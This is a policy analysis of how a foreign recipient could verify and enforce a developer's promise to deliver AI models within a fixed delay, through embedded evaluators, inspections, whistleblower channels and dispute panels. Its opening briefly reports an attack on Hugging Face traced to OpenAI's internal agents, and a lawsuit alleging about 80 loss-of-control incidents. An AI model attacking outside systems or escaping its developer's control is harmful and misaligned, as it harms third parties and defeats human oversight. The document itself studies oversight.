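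The investigation of the Hugging Face attack gave outsiders a close look at what OpenAI's internal agents had done. METR worked with Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July and METR published its findings on 26 August, so the work probably took no more than about five weeks. METR counted about 1,200 agents, which had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, so it seems to have had detailed logs. Such logs could also show when a model was used. But the investigation covered a single incident, and OpenAI let the investigators in after the attack had become public. A recipient cannot rely on a similar incident to get access to records of the model it cares about.

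METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, an earlier assessment of internal models at four companies, describes more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence than in previous external evaluations, although the companies still approved what METR could disclose.

Government institutes generally test models for a short time near release. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found that no outside evaluator had more than three weeks of continuous access to an OpenAI model before release. The testers it lists include CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute. The deepest access covered models without safety filters and helpful-only versions. Such tests would show what K can do, but not when staff began to use it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) similarly argues that tests of a nearly finished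 model miss risks that arise while the developer uses it internally.

### The September pledges and what followed

In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, and Altman promised that evaluators at OpenAI would have "employee-like access". Both companies have since let some evaluators in, on different terms.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, announced that METR had begun work. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, describes company laptops, office space and access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. An inspector could find out when K was first used without seeing any of these, but it might be harder to establish whether K descends from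 J without seeing the architecture.

OpenAI announced its four assessors a month later. The table summarises the main terms at both companies, as Reuters, OpenAI and the evaluators describe them.

| Evaluator | Team and period | What it can examine | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, from October | Internal systems, with three exclusions | Its own findings, after narrow redactions |
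| SecureBio at Anthropic | Early stage | Chemical and biological chapter of the August risk report | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Agreed models, training data and selected staff | Two reports, after redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A few models, including at least one internal-only model | Nothing about internal-only models |
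| METR at OpenAI | Two planned assessments | OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, then its monitoring | Findings, after redactions |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | First phase | The inner workings of models in training | Some findings, though it mainly serves OpenAI's researchers |

OpenAI's terms fall short of what Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, points out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. That would matter a great deal to a lag inspector, because the best clue to when OpenAI's mathematical model improved is a Slack thread.

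Apollo can speak freely only to staff whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer told Apollo that staff had used K since 1 March, OpenAI could decline to confirm it. Apollo could then report the refusal and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions, but it could not publish the date.

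Transluce's agreement is even less suitable for a lag guarantee, because it bars Transluce from writing about the models a recipient most wants to know about. However, Transluce's complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. A recipient could ask for a similar arrangement in which the registrar receives the unredacted report and publishes only whether the developer is meeting the lag.

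OpenAI replied to its critics that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators. It has already agreed to a second, fuller assessment by Transluce in early 2027. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI chose credible evaluators and deserves some credit for running the programme voluntarily, which seems fair. But because the programme is voluntary, OpenAI can end it, so it is a weak basis for a guarantee.

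How far a recipient should trust an inspector also depends on the inspector's financial ties to the developer. METR and Transluce accept computing resources from the companies they assess, but no payment. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture for its evaluations. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture also run a joint business group, and that a group of evaluators has called for embedded evaluators to have no other significant business with the companies they assess. A lag guarantee should apply that rule to the inspector and the registrar.

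### Legal powers, and telling a foreign state

Illinois will require independent audits of AI developers from January 2028. Transformer reports that the auditors will check whether a company follows its own safety plan, but not whether the plan is adequate. This could help a recipient, because if the developer committed in its plan to recording every model before staff use it for real work, the auditors would have to check that it does.

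The European Commission has had stronger powers since 2 August 2026. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, it can evaluate a general-purpose model to investigate systemic risks, or if the documents it has requested are insufficient. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. A developer that refuses could be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Commission would need the company's records to establish when K was first used, and the powers don't cover models that fall outside the act.

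The White House Accord may add little, because its signatories choose their own auditors and OpenAI says its four embedded assessments support its commitments under the accord. California's lawsuit against OpenAI might reveal more. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state sued in November, alleging about 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. If the case goes far enough for the state to demand documents, those documents may show which internal models staff were using and when, though a court could keep them sealed.

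Of these bodies, only the Commission has a clear legal route to share confidential findings with a non-EU state, under a confidentiality arrangement. The Illinois audits serve Illinois law, and the accord's auditors work for the companies. An auditor that told a foreign ministry about K without the developer's consent would probably break its contract. Embedded evaluators can inform a foreign state only by publishing. METR works with the UK's AI Security Institute and provides technical help to the European AI Office, but neither relationship would entitle it to pass on information a developer has redacted.

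The UK institute tests American models before release, although it belongs to a foreign government. So American developers will sometimes show an unreleased model to another government if they trust the agency involved. A recipient needs the developer's consent to inspection in writing. The contract should name the inspector, authorise it to report to the registrar and have the guarantor agree not to treat those reports as restricted exports.

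### When concealment pays

An inspection does not have to be certain to find a hidden model. It has to make hiding one a bad bet. Let G be what the developer gains by concealing a model successfully, P its net loss if an inspector catches it, and p the chance of being caught. The expected value of concealment is:

(1 − p) × G − p × P

A false declaration has a positive expected payoff when p, the chance of being caught, is below G / (G + P), where G is the gain if the developer isn't caught and P is the penalty if it is. With a gain of 3 and a penalty of 12, the threshold is 3/15, or 0.2. If the developer thinks its chance of being caught is higher than 20%, it does better by being honest.

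If each unit is $100 million, the penalty is $1.2 billion. For a developer with annual revenue of $40 billion, that is 3% of revenue, the same percentage as the AI Act's maximum fine. If the only penalty were $1 million, New York's maximum for a first failure to file a required document, the threshold would be above 99%, and no realistic inspection would deter anyone. A recipient can therefore gain as much by negotiating a larger penalty as by negotiating more inspections.

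Suppose the developer has 40 clusters (groups of linked chips), two of them run an undeclared model, and the inspector picks eight at random. The chance of missing both is (32/40) × (31/39), or about 0.64, so the chance of finding at least one is about 0.36. That is well above the threshold, even though the inspector skips 32 clusters.

This result assumes that the model is running when the inspector arrives. K's developer wants to conceal only 40 days of use. If the inspector comes on one random day in each 91-day quarter and looks only at what is running, the chance that the visit falls within those 40 days is 0.44. The overall chance of detection drops to 0.16, which is too low. Logs solve this problem. If each cluster records every model it has loaded in the past 180 days, a visit in May or June could still find what ran in March. A contract should require the developer to keep these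 logs for at least 180 days, and preferably to send copies to a store that it cannot edit.

Inspections also produce false alarms. If each honest cluster has a 2% chance of showing a mismatch the developer can't explain, such as a forgotten test build, about 15% of inspections of eight clusters will turn up at least one. A $1.2 billion penalty can't follow automatically from a single mismatch, so some real violations will go unpunished while the parties argue. This lowers the effective chance of being caught, and the developer will take that into account.

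The model treats the developer as one calculating decision-maker, but companies don't always act that way. A manager who wants to keep K for another month may think only of that month's work and not know the size of the penalty. Others may refuse to sign a false declaration however good the odds of escaping detection. The calculation is most useful for comparing contracts, since nobody can measure the gain precisely.

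### Managed access

Developers will object that an inspector who reads their logs will see prompts, code and research plans. Governments had a similar objection to inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997. Any member can request a challenge inspection of a site in another member state. The inspected state must admit the team, but it may limit what the team sees, a practice called managed access. The state can remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and restrict chemical analysis to checking whether banned or controlled substances are present. It can also ask the inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of visiting them all. If it withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to resolve the inspectors' concern in another way.

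The state has up to 108 hours after the team arrives in the country to let it inside the site's perimeter. Meanwhile, the inspectors can monitor vehicles leaving the site. By 2025, no member had ever requested a challenge inspection.

For a lag guarantee, managed access could work as follows.

1. The inspector gives notice. The developer and its cloud company immediately freeze the past 180 days of scheduler logs, access lists and records of model hashes.
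2. The inspector picks eight of the 40 clusters at random.
3. The developer's staff run the inspector's program on the frozen records, on the company's own machines. For each set of weights, the program shows the date it was first loaded and whether its hash is on the register.
4. If a hash is missing from the register, the developer explains it, for example by showing that the weights are a checkpoint from a declared training run. The inspector sees the relevant log lines with names and prompts covered.
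5. The inspector tells the registrar whether the declaration holds, and which requests the developer refused.

Freezing the logs serves the same purpose as watching the exits, but it has to happen faster because an administrator can delete a log in seconds, while moving chemical equipment takes hours or days.

The developer keeps its code, its prompts and the design of K private, which makes the inspector's findings less certain. Without seeing the prompts, the inspector may be unable to tell an evaluation of K from an engineer's daily use of it. The next table shows the chance of finding an undeclared model in at least one cluster, both if the inspector always recognises the model and if these restrictions let the inspector recognise it in only half of the affected clusters it inspects.

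| Clusters running the model | 8 inspected, always recognised | 8 inspected, recognised half the time | 16 inspected, recognised half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.60 |

With two clusters running the model, managed access cuts the chance of detection from 0.36 to 0.19, just below the threshold of 0.2, so the developer would again gain from concealment. The parties could restore the original chance of detection by doubling the number of clusters inspected, or they could raise the penalty from 12 to 13, which would lower the threshold to just under 0.19. Raising the penalty is cheaper, provided the recipient can collect it.

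A developer that uses the model widely is easier to catch than one that restricts it to a single cluster. That suits a lag guarantee, since a model that the whole company uses gives the developer a larger advantage than one that only a few researchers use. But a small team working on K's successor could still gain a great deal from using the model on one cluster.

The inspector should also report refusals, as Transluce has promised to do at OpenAI. Suppose the recipient thinks there is a 10% chance that a developer is cheating. Suppose also that honest developers refuse a particular request 20% of the time to protect real secrets, and cheating ones refuse 80% of the time. A refusal then raises the chance that the developer is cheating to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18), or about 31%, so most developers that refuse would still be honest. The inspector should therefore ask for the same information in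 another form, such as the cloud company's copy of the records, before anyone alleges a breach.

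## Whistleblowers and the record of contracts tied to secret prices

Inspectors look at a developer's records a few times a year, but its staff work with its models every day. If 900 engineers start using K on 1 March and the developer leaves it off the register, any of them could report that staff have had a model better than J since the start of March. They could do so without understanding how the company trained K or taking any documents.

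A large staff makes a report likely even if each person is very unlikely to speak. If each person has a one in a thousand chance of reporting, and they decide independently, the chance of at least one report is 59% for 900 engineers and 4% for a team of 40. In the earlier example of a developer weighing whether to cheat, concealment was no longer worthwhile once the chance of detection passed 20%. Staff reports alone would reach that level with 224 people at one in a thousand each, or with 23 people at one in a hundred. The developer could restrict K to a smaller team, but then K would help it less. Colleagues share managers and a fear of losing their jobs, so they don't decide independently, and the true chance is probably lower.

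Kwon and Casper warn that under one bill in Congress, a company could run a powerful internal system for years and regulators would find out only from a whistleblower or an eventual release. They add that whistleblowing depends on insiders who recognise a problem, understand why it matters to a regulator and accept the risk to their careers.

Staff would find it unusually hard to recognise a false declaration under a lag guarantee. An engineer who uses K every day sees nothing wrong, because companies are free to use their own models, and the engineer has never read the confidential declaration that gives the wrong date. The contract could easily fix this by requiring the developer to show each model's registered Start Date in the tool staff use to access it. Anyone who had used K in March and saw "10 April" would know that the declaration was false.

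The career risk is harder to remove. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) describe how Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In January 2026 it fired a safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the firing was unrelated to her objections, and she disputes the reason it gave. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and other employees may well keep quiet.

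### Who may report what, and to whom

California's SB 53 has the most specific whistleblower protection now in force. It bars frontier developers from silencing or punishing a "covered employee", meaning one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". That would include some of the staff who test K, but not most of those who use it to write code. Contractors are also excluded. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 53* (2025), lists their removal among the changes lawmakers made to meet opponents' concerns.

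A covered employee may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate. The report must concern a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk or a violation of SB 53's transparency rules. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and give the whistleblower monthly updates. An employee who sues over retaliation must show that the report contributed to the employer's action. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the report. That rule helps employees in disputes like the one over the fired executive, where the company holds most of the evidence about its motives.

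Unlike the rest of the law, the protection for reports of danger applies to any foundation model, however little computation went into training it, as long as the company has trained or begun to train at least one model above 10^26 operations. So a safety researcher could report a danger from a smaller model that the developer never has to mention in its quarterly summaries.

Other Californian employees can rely on section 1102.5 of the state's labour code, which protects reports of violations of law. SB 53 explicitly preserves their right to report breaches of the act under that section. The attorney general also runs a hotline and must keep callers' identities confidential during the first review.

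New York's RAISE Act has no equivalent provision, as Kwon and Casper found in January 2026. Section 740 of the state's general labour law fills part of the gap. It protects employees, former employees and some independent contractors who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of law or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. They may report to a supervisor or a "public body", meaning an American legislature, court or agency. Sayidali and colleagues single out New York because most state laws protect only reports of lawbreaking.

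In the EU, the Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It protects employees, former employees, contractors and job applicants who have reasonable grounds to believe their information is true. They can report inside the company, to a national authority or to an EU body. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, opened an online channel for anonymous reports in November 2025. The directive treats a qualifying report as lawful even when it contains trade secrets, but an American court would not have to follow that rule in a case about an engineer in San Francisco.

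The main federal proposal is the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025. It would cover current and former employees and contractors. The bill, as published by the U.S. Congress, would protect reports to regulators, the attorney general, law enforcement agencies and members of Congress. An employee could report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security even if the company had broken no law. Luskin explains in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* that the employee would only have to act in good faith. That is a much lower bar than California's definition of catastrophic risk.

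The bill had not passed by early November. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that Grassley tried to fast-track it in late September. In June he and Senator Chris Coons had also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. But a vote to open the Senate's debate on that bill failed 50 to 46 in July, and the debate had still not begun in early November, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes lawmakers still trying to add chip export provisions to the defence bill that month. A new Congress with Democratic majorities takes over in January.

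| Law | Who has protection | What they may report | To whom | Does it cover a hidden model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Staff who manage the risk of critical safety incidents | Catastrophic danger, or a breach of SB 53 | Attorney general, federal authorities, managers | Only if hiding it breaks SB 53 or creates such a danger |
| California labour code, section 1102.5 | Employees | Violations of law | Government agencies, managers | Only if hiding it breaks a law |
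| New York labour law, section 740 | Employees, former employees, some contractors | Violations of law, or substantial and specific danger | Supervisors, American public bodies | Only if hiding it breaks a law or creates such a danger |
| EU directive | Workers, former workers, contractors, applicants | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act | The company, national authorities, the AI Office | Only if hiding it breaks the AI Act |
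| Federal bill, not in force | Employees, former employees, contractors | Violations of federal law on AI, security lapses, or substantial and specific danger | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress | Only if hiding it breaks a federal law or creates such a danger |

### Turning a broken promise into a violation of law

None of these laws protects someone merely for reporting that a developer has broken an access promise. Using K for 40 days before declaring it does not by itself endanger anyone, and a breach of contract is usually not a violation of law. Two changes to the agreement would bring such a report under existing laws.

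The developer could put the promise to register every frontier model before staff use it for real work into its published safety framework. SB 53 requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks, so leaving K off the register would then violate the law, and any Californian employee could report it under section 1102.5. This would work only for models above the 10^26 threshold, since the framework duty covers no others.

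The second change covers models of any size. The developer could keep its full declaration with the registrar and file only the officer's signed statement of completeness with a federal agency. Section 1001 of the US criminal code makes it a crime to make a knowingly false and material statement to the federal government in a matter within its jurisdiction. The maximum prison sentence is normally five years. If K was missing from the list and the officer knew it, an engineer who reported K would be reporting a suspected federal crime. The guarantor would probably first have to make an agency formally responsible for the guarantee, so that the statement fell within its jurisdiction.

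### Telling a foreign state

Both changes help an engineer who reports to an American official. But the recipient is a foreign state, and an engineer who reports directly to its ministry is in a much worse position.

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives whistleblowers immunity from liability under federal and state trade-secret law on three conditions: the disclosure must be confidential, it must go to a lawyer or, directly or indirectly, to a federal, state or local official, and its sole purpose must be to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An engineer who confidentially tells the recipient's embassy about K fails the second condition and, without changes like those above, the third.

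The engineer could also face prosecution. Under the US law on economic espionage, a person who passes on a trade secret without authorisation, knowing that this will benefit a foreign government, can be imprisoned for up to 15 years. Defence lawyers could argue that a model's existence alone is not a trade secret, since OpenAI and Anthropic have published charts of models they have not released. That argument is weakest for a model the developer has worked to hide, because a trade secret is information that has economic value from being secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Even a small risk of prosecution would deter most people.

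The immunity does not cover reports to a treaty body, because its staff, like a ministry's, are not American officials. The engineer could tell a lawyer in confidence, and the lawyer could take the report to a US agency, but the immunity does not cover a lawyer who passes it to the recipient. The federal bill would not protect reports to another government either, and it treats lapses that might let foreign entities acquire AI technology as something to report.

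So the recipient depends on an American official to receive a report and decide whether to pass it on. That official works for the guarantor, which the report may embarrass. California's attorney general may forward reports from covered employees, but only to the American bodies that may receive incident reports.

The developer can close much of this gap. The espionage offence generally requires a lack of authorisation, and a company can authorise its staff to disclose its own secrets. The contract could therefore require the developer to authorise everyone who works for it, irrevocably and in advance, to tell the registrar that a model exists, what it can do and when its use began. It would then be hard for the developer to sue an informant, or for a prosecutor to call the report theft. The authorisation would not bind the government on classified work. To cover that work, and to give informants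 certainty elsewhere, Congress would have to add the registrar to the list of people whom a whistleblower may tell.

### Oracle and the government's discount

For decades, the US government has bought goods under contracts whose promises depend on the seller's secrets, and whistleblowers have exposed sellers that broke those promises.

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates supply contracts that other federal agencies buy from. Many of these contracts contain a price reductions clause. The vendor discloses its discounts to commercial customers, the two sides choose one customer or group as a reference, and the government's price keeps a fixed relationship to what that reference pays. Suppose the reference customers pay $800 and the government pays $760, or 95% as much. If the vendor cuts the reference price to $500, the government's price must fall to $475.

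This resembles a lag guarantee. The government knows its own price, as the recipient knows what its own model can do, but only the vendor knows all its commercial prices. A vendor that hides the cut to $500 keeps an extra $285 on every sale. The clause also has exemptions, including one for some very large commercial orders, so a vendor can argue that a discount doesn't count.

Oracle sold software under a GSA contract from 1998 to 2006. Paul Frascella, a former employee, sued in 2007 under the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue on the government's behalf over false claims for public money. He alleged that Oracle had given commercial customers deeper discounts than it disclosed, and had arranged some deals to avoid triggering the contract's price-reduction clause. The Justice Department joined the case in 2010. In October 2011 Oracle agreed to pay $199.5 million plus interest,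 without admitting wrongdoing, and Frascella received $40 million of it.

### Wyeth and Medicaid's best price

Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, uses a similar rule for drugs. Manufacturers pay the programme a rebate on each unit of a brand-name drug. In the years at issue, the basic rebate was either 15.1% of the average manufacturer price or the difference between that average and the "best price", whichever was larger. The best price was the lowest price the manufacturer gave any private buyer, with some exceptions. The manufacturer calculates both prices and reports them confidentially to the government.

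The rule excluded "nominal" prices, those below 10% of the average, so that companies could sell drugs to charities for almost nothing. It also required a company that sold drugs as a bundle to spread the total discount across them. Suppose a pill and an injection each have an average price of $100, and a hospital that takes both pays $6 for the pill and $80 for the injection. If the company ignores the bundle, the pill's price is nominal and doesn't count, so the company might pay a rebate of only $15.10 on it. If the company spreads the discount as required, the hospital is paying $86 for drugs worth $200, or 43% of the average price, so the pill's best price is $43 and its rebate is $57.

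The government accused Wyeth of hiding a bundle of this kind between 2001 and 2006. The company gave thousands of hospitals deep discounts on its stomach-acid drug Protonix, up to about 94% on the pill, if they stocked both the pill and the intravenous version. According to the Justice Department, Wyeth expected patients to stay on the pill after they left hospital, when Medicaid and other insurers would pay close to full price. Lauren Kieff, a former sales representative for the rival company AstraZeneca, and William LaCorte, a doctor in New Orleans, each brought a suit. Pfizer, which had bought Wyeth in 2009, settled in April 2016 for $784.6 million, also without Wyeth admitting liability. The two whistleblowers received about $98 million.

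| | Oracle | Wyeth |
|---|---|---|
| Promise | Government price tracks chosen commercial customers' price | Rebate tracks the lowest price to almost any private buyer |
| Alleged concealment | Undisclosed discounts, and deals built to avoid the clause | A bundled discount left out of the reported price |
| Source | Former employee | Former employee of a competitor, and a doctor |
| From suit to settlement | More than four years | More than twelve years |
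| Settlement | $199.5 million plus interest | $784.6 million |
| Informants' share | $40 million | About $98 million |

### How far the comparison holds

These cases show that a buyer can hold a seller to a promise about terms the buyer cannot see, and that the seller may have to pay a great deal years later. In both, the alleged concealment relied on how a term was defined. One deal seemed to fall outside the clause, and one price looked exempt if the rest of the bundle was ignored. This suggests that a dishonest developer would exploit a definition too, most obviously that of "testing" in the model clause for K. Engineers' evidence is most useful on that point because they know whether K's answers went into the company's code.

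But lawsuits this slow could not enforce a lag guarantee in time. Oracle settled about 1,600 days after Frascella sued. A developer releasing a new flagship every 75 days, OpenAI's recent pace, would have released 21 in that time. By then, K would be of no use to the recipient. A penalty of this kind can still deter a developer that expects to be around to pay it.

Each secret price also left evidence outside the company, because every discounted sale had a buyer and an invoice. Thousands of hospitals knew what they paid for Protonix, which is how two people who never worked for Wyeth could accuse it. Internal use of K produces no invoice, and the only evidence of it outside the developer may be held by the cloud company, an outside tester or contractors who grade the model's answers. A reporting channel should be open to all of them, because SB 53's protection for safety staff does not cover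 everyone in these groups.

The buyer in both cases was the government whose courts heard them. Under the False Claims Act it could collect three times its losses, and a court could order the companies to produce their records. A foreign ministry suing an American developer would have to rely on whatever its contract provided. Informants under the False Claims Act normally receive between 15% and 30% of what the government recovers, while the pending federal AI bill pays them nothing, according to Legal 500. Other reward schemes might occasionally apply. The Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, rewards reports of securities fraud, which could include falsely telling investors that the company is honouring a guarantee. The False Claims Act would apply only if American public money were at stake.

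Settlements cover only the sellers who were caught, so they are poor evidence of how often vendors cheat. The GSA itself now relies less on its clause. In 2016 it began letting some vendors stop tracking a reference customer if they reported what agencies actually paid. The equivalent for AI would be to test the model the recipient receives and stop asking about the developer's internal models. Reporting prices works for office software, where the government can compare offers from many sellers. But if the better model is secret, the recipient has nothing comparable to test its own model against.

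### A reporting channel for a lag guarantee

The following terms would give the recipient most of what made the price cases possible.

1. The Registrar shall appoint a Reporting Officer, whose contact details the Developer shall give to everyone with access to an internal model, including contractors.
2. The Developer authorises any person to tell the Reporting Officer, in confidence, that a model exists, what it can do and when its use began. No agreement with the Developer limits this right.
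3. The Developer shall display each model's registered Start Date wherever staff use the model.
4. The Guarantor shall protect such reports in its own law from civil claims, prosecution and retaliation.
5. The Registrar shall pay [$20 million] to the first person whose report leads it to confirm an undeclared model or a false Start Date, from a fund that the Developer pays into when it signs.
6. A person who reports in good faith keeps the protection even if the report proves wrong. A person who knowingly reports a falsehood loses it.

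The Reporting Officer should work for the registrar, because an engineer may not trust the developer's own hotline and cannot safely use the recipient's embassy. Paragraph 1 borrows from the Defend Trade Secrets Act, under which an employer that leaves the Act's whistleblower immunity out of an employee's confidentiality agreement cannot claim extra damages or legal fees from that employee. Paragraph 2 would also override terms like those that limit which OpenAI staff Apollo may speak to freely.

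The developer cannot deliver paragraph 4 itself, because that requires Congress to act. If Congress does not act, the contract still has the authorisation in paragraph 2 and the statement of completeness filed with a federal agency. A recipient could sign on that basis but should expect fewer reports.

The reward has to outweigh what the informant stands to lose. Suppose an engineer has $10 million in pay and equity at risk, a 30% chance of exposure, and a 50% chance that the registrar will confirm the report. The expected loss is $3 million, so any reward above $6 million is worth the risk financially. A $20 million reward leaves a margin for non-financial losses and is under 2% of the $1.2 billion penalty in the inspection example. A percentage of that penalty on the False Claims Act's scale would start at $180 million, which might tempt people to invent a case, or to delay reporting a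 real one while the breach grew. Paying the full reward only for reports made within 60 days of discovering the falsehood would discourage waiting.

The whistleblower's reward must not come from the recipient of the access. An engineer who took $20 million from a foreign government for revealing a secret model would look like a spy to a jury, whatever the contract said.

Some reports will be wrong, because staff may know K only by a codename and not realise that the developer has registered it under another, or a competitor may pay someone to make trouble. The Reporting Officer should therefore ask for details that the registrar can check, such as the model's internal name, the first day the informant used it and a piece of work that the company kept. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the developer is hiding a model, and that a report arrives 60% of the time if it is and 10% of the time if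 it isn't. A report alone then raises the chance to 24%. If true reports pass the check 90% of the time and mistaken ones 5% of the time, a report that passes raises the chance to 85%, which is enough to justify a close look at the logs but not a penalty.

The registrar also has to investigate without exposing the informant. If 12 people use K and an inspector asks about K the morning after one of them calls the registrar, the developer has 12 suspects. The registrar could wait a few weeks and include K's cluster in a routine inspection, among others chosen at random. The developer must keep 180 days of logs, so a short wait would lose little evidence.

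The hardest case is a developer that gives K to ten trusted people on two clusters. If each person has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is about 10%. An inspection under managed access would find the model 19% of the time. Concealment stops being worthwhile at a 20% chance of detection, so neither the whistleblower channel nor inspections would deter the developer alone. If the two are independent, their combined chance of detection is 27%, which would be enough.

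## Handling a suspected breach

The developer of model K registers 10 April as the date of first internal use and delivers K on 7 October, 180 days later. The next day an engineer tells the registrar's Reporting Officer that staff have used K for real work since 1 March. If the engineer is right, K was due on 28 August and arrived 40 days late.

Research on AI agreements offers little guidance on how to handle a suspected breach. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, find no structured way to judge whether the proposed agreements are enforceable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists the "escalation ladder" for violations as an open question, and *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) suggests borrowing from the World Trade Organization's dispute settlement system. Arms-control agreements are more specific, and most of the deadlines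 below come from them.

### From query to remedy

The registrar checks the details the engineer gave, then sends the developer a query on 12 October. The developer must freeze its logs that day. The query should cover every model the developer has registered since January, because a query about K alone could expose the engineer.

| Step | Time allowed | Deadline for K |
|---|---|---|
| Developer answers the query | 5 days | 17 October |
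| Developer produces its records | 10 days | 27 October |
| Panel decides the date | 15 days | 11 November |
| Remedy begins | 5 days | 16 November |

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's article on *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, a state has 10 days to answer a request for clarification. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty shortens this to five days and requires an acknowledgement within 36 hours, and they think even five days may be too long for AI. K's developer only has to confirm or correct K's date. If it admits the date was 1 March, the parties can go straight to the remedy.

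A panel of three, with one member from each side and an independent third, should make the finding. The registrar should not, because it accepted the date of 10 April and might be slow to admit a mistake. The 2015 agreement that limited Iran's nuclear programme provided for a similar board and also gave it 15 days, according to the text on the German Federal Foreign Office website. That board's opinion was not binding, but the recipient should insist that the panel's finding is. All three members, including the recipient's appointee, would read the records on the developer's premises under a duty of secrecy.

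The whole procedure takes 35 days, as the main stages of the Iranian one were scheduled to. It should not take longer, because 35 days is already almost as long as the delay in dispute. The Iranian deadlines slipped because the participants could extend them by consensus. According to Iran Watch, France, Germany and the United Kingdom opened a dispute on 14 January 2020, and the participants extended the first stage on 23 January, then indefinitely on 4 February. A lag guarantee should allow one extension of at most ten days.

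The remedy in a lag guarantee should also take effect if the developer's appointee resigns or the panel misses its deadline. The Iran nuclear deal had a similar default. Once a participant told the UN Security Council that Iran was in serious breach, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, so a veto could not protect Iran. The three European governments used this provision in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later.

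The recipient must also establish who is responsible. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) raises the question of how to tell whether a government is behind a company's violation. The guarantor may have seen K in a pre-release review without knowing when staff first used it. The contract should require the guarantor to give the panel any dated evidence it holds, and should treat a refusal as the guarantor's own breach. A government order that blocks delivery, like the one of June 2026, is also the guarantor's breach, and the panel need not then examine K's start date.

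### Evidence that would settle the date

Under the model clause, use begins when K's outputs first enter a product, code base or publication. The best evidence would be a dated piece of K's work. Suppose the engineer points to a software fix that the company adopted on 3 March, and the logs show that a model with K's hash wrote it. That proves use by 3 March, so K was due on 30 August and came at least 38 days late. If the access list shows that 900 engineers got K on 1 March and requests jumped that day, the panel could reasonably find that K was the full 40 days late. The developer's timestamped declaration is much weaker evidence, because a late registration passes every check. A log that shows K running in January is also weak evidence, because it is consistent with honest testing.

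If a developer keeps its logs for only 180 days, the minimum suggested for inspections, then by the day it delivers K it will have deleted all logs from before 10 April, including the March records, shortly before the recipient has any reason to ask for them. If the recipient has 180 days after delivery to complain, the developer needs to keep K's records for 400 days from first use, 220 until delivery and 180 afterwards.

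### Who has to prove what

The party that makes a claim normally has to prove it, but the recipient would need records that only the developer has. The International Court of Justice dealt with a similar problem after two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in 1946, killing 45 sailors. Britain could not prove who had laid the mines. According to the summary of the court's *Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (1949), Albania's exclusive control of its territory did not shift the burden of proof but did entitle Britain to "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence".

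The court then inferred that Albania had known about the mines, because Albania had kept a close watch on those waters and experts found that its lookouts must have noticed an operation lasting at least two hours. The court did not accept Britain's claim that Albania had colluded with Yugoslavia to lay the mines, because such a serious charge needed more certainty. A panel might similarly infer from circumstantial evidence that K was in use in March, but demand stronger proof before finding that the developer's executives had lied.

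Without a special rule, a developer in a dispute before a court or tribunal could withhold its records and argue that the recipient had proved nothing. The World Trade Organization's appeal judges have ruled that panels may draw adverse inferences when a government refuses to supply information, according to the Government of Canada's *Dispute Settlement* page. Panels have seldom used this power, however, so a recipient should not depend on it.

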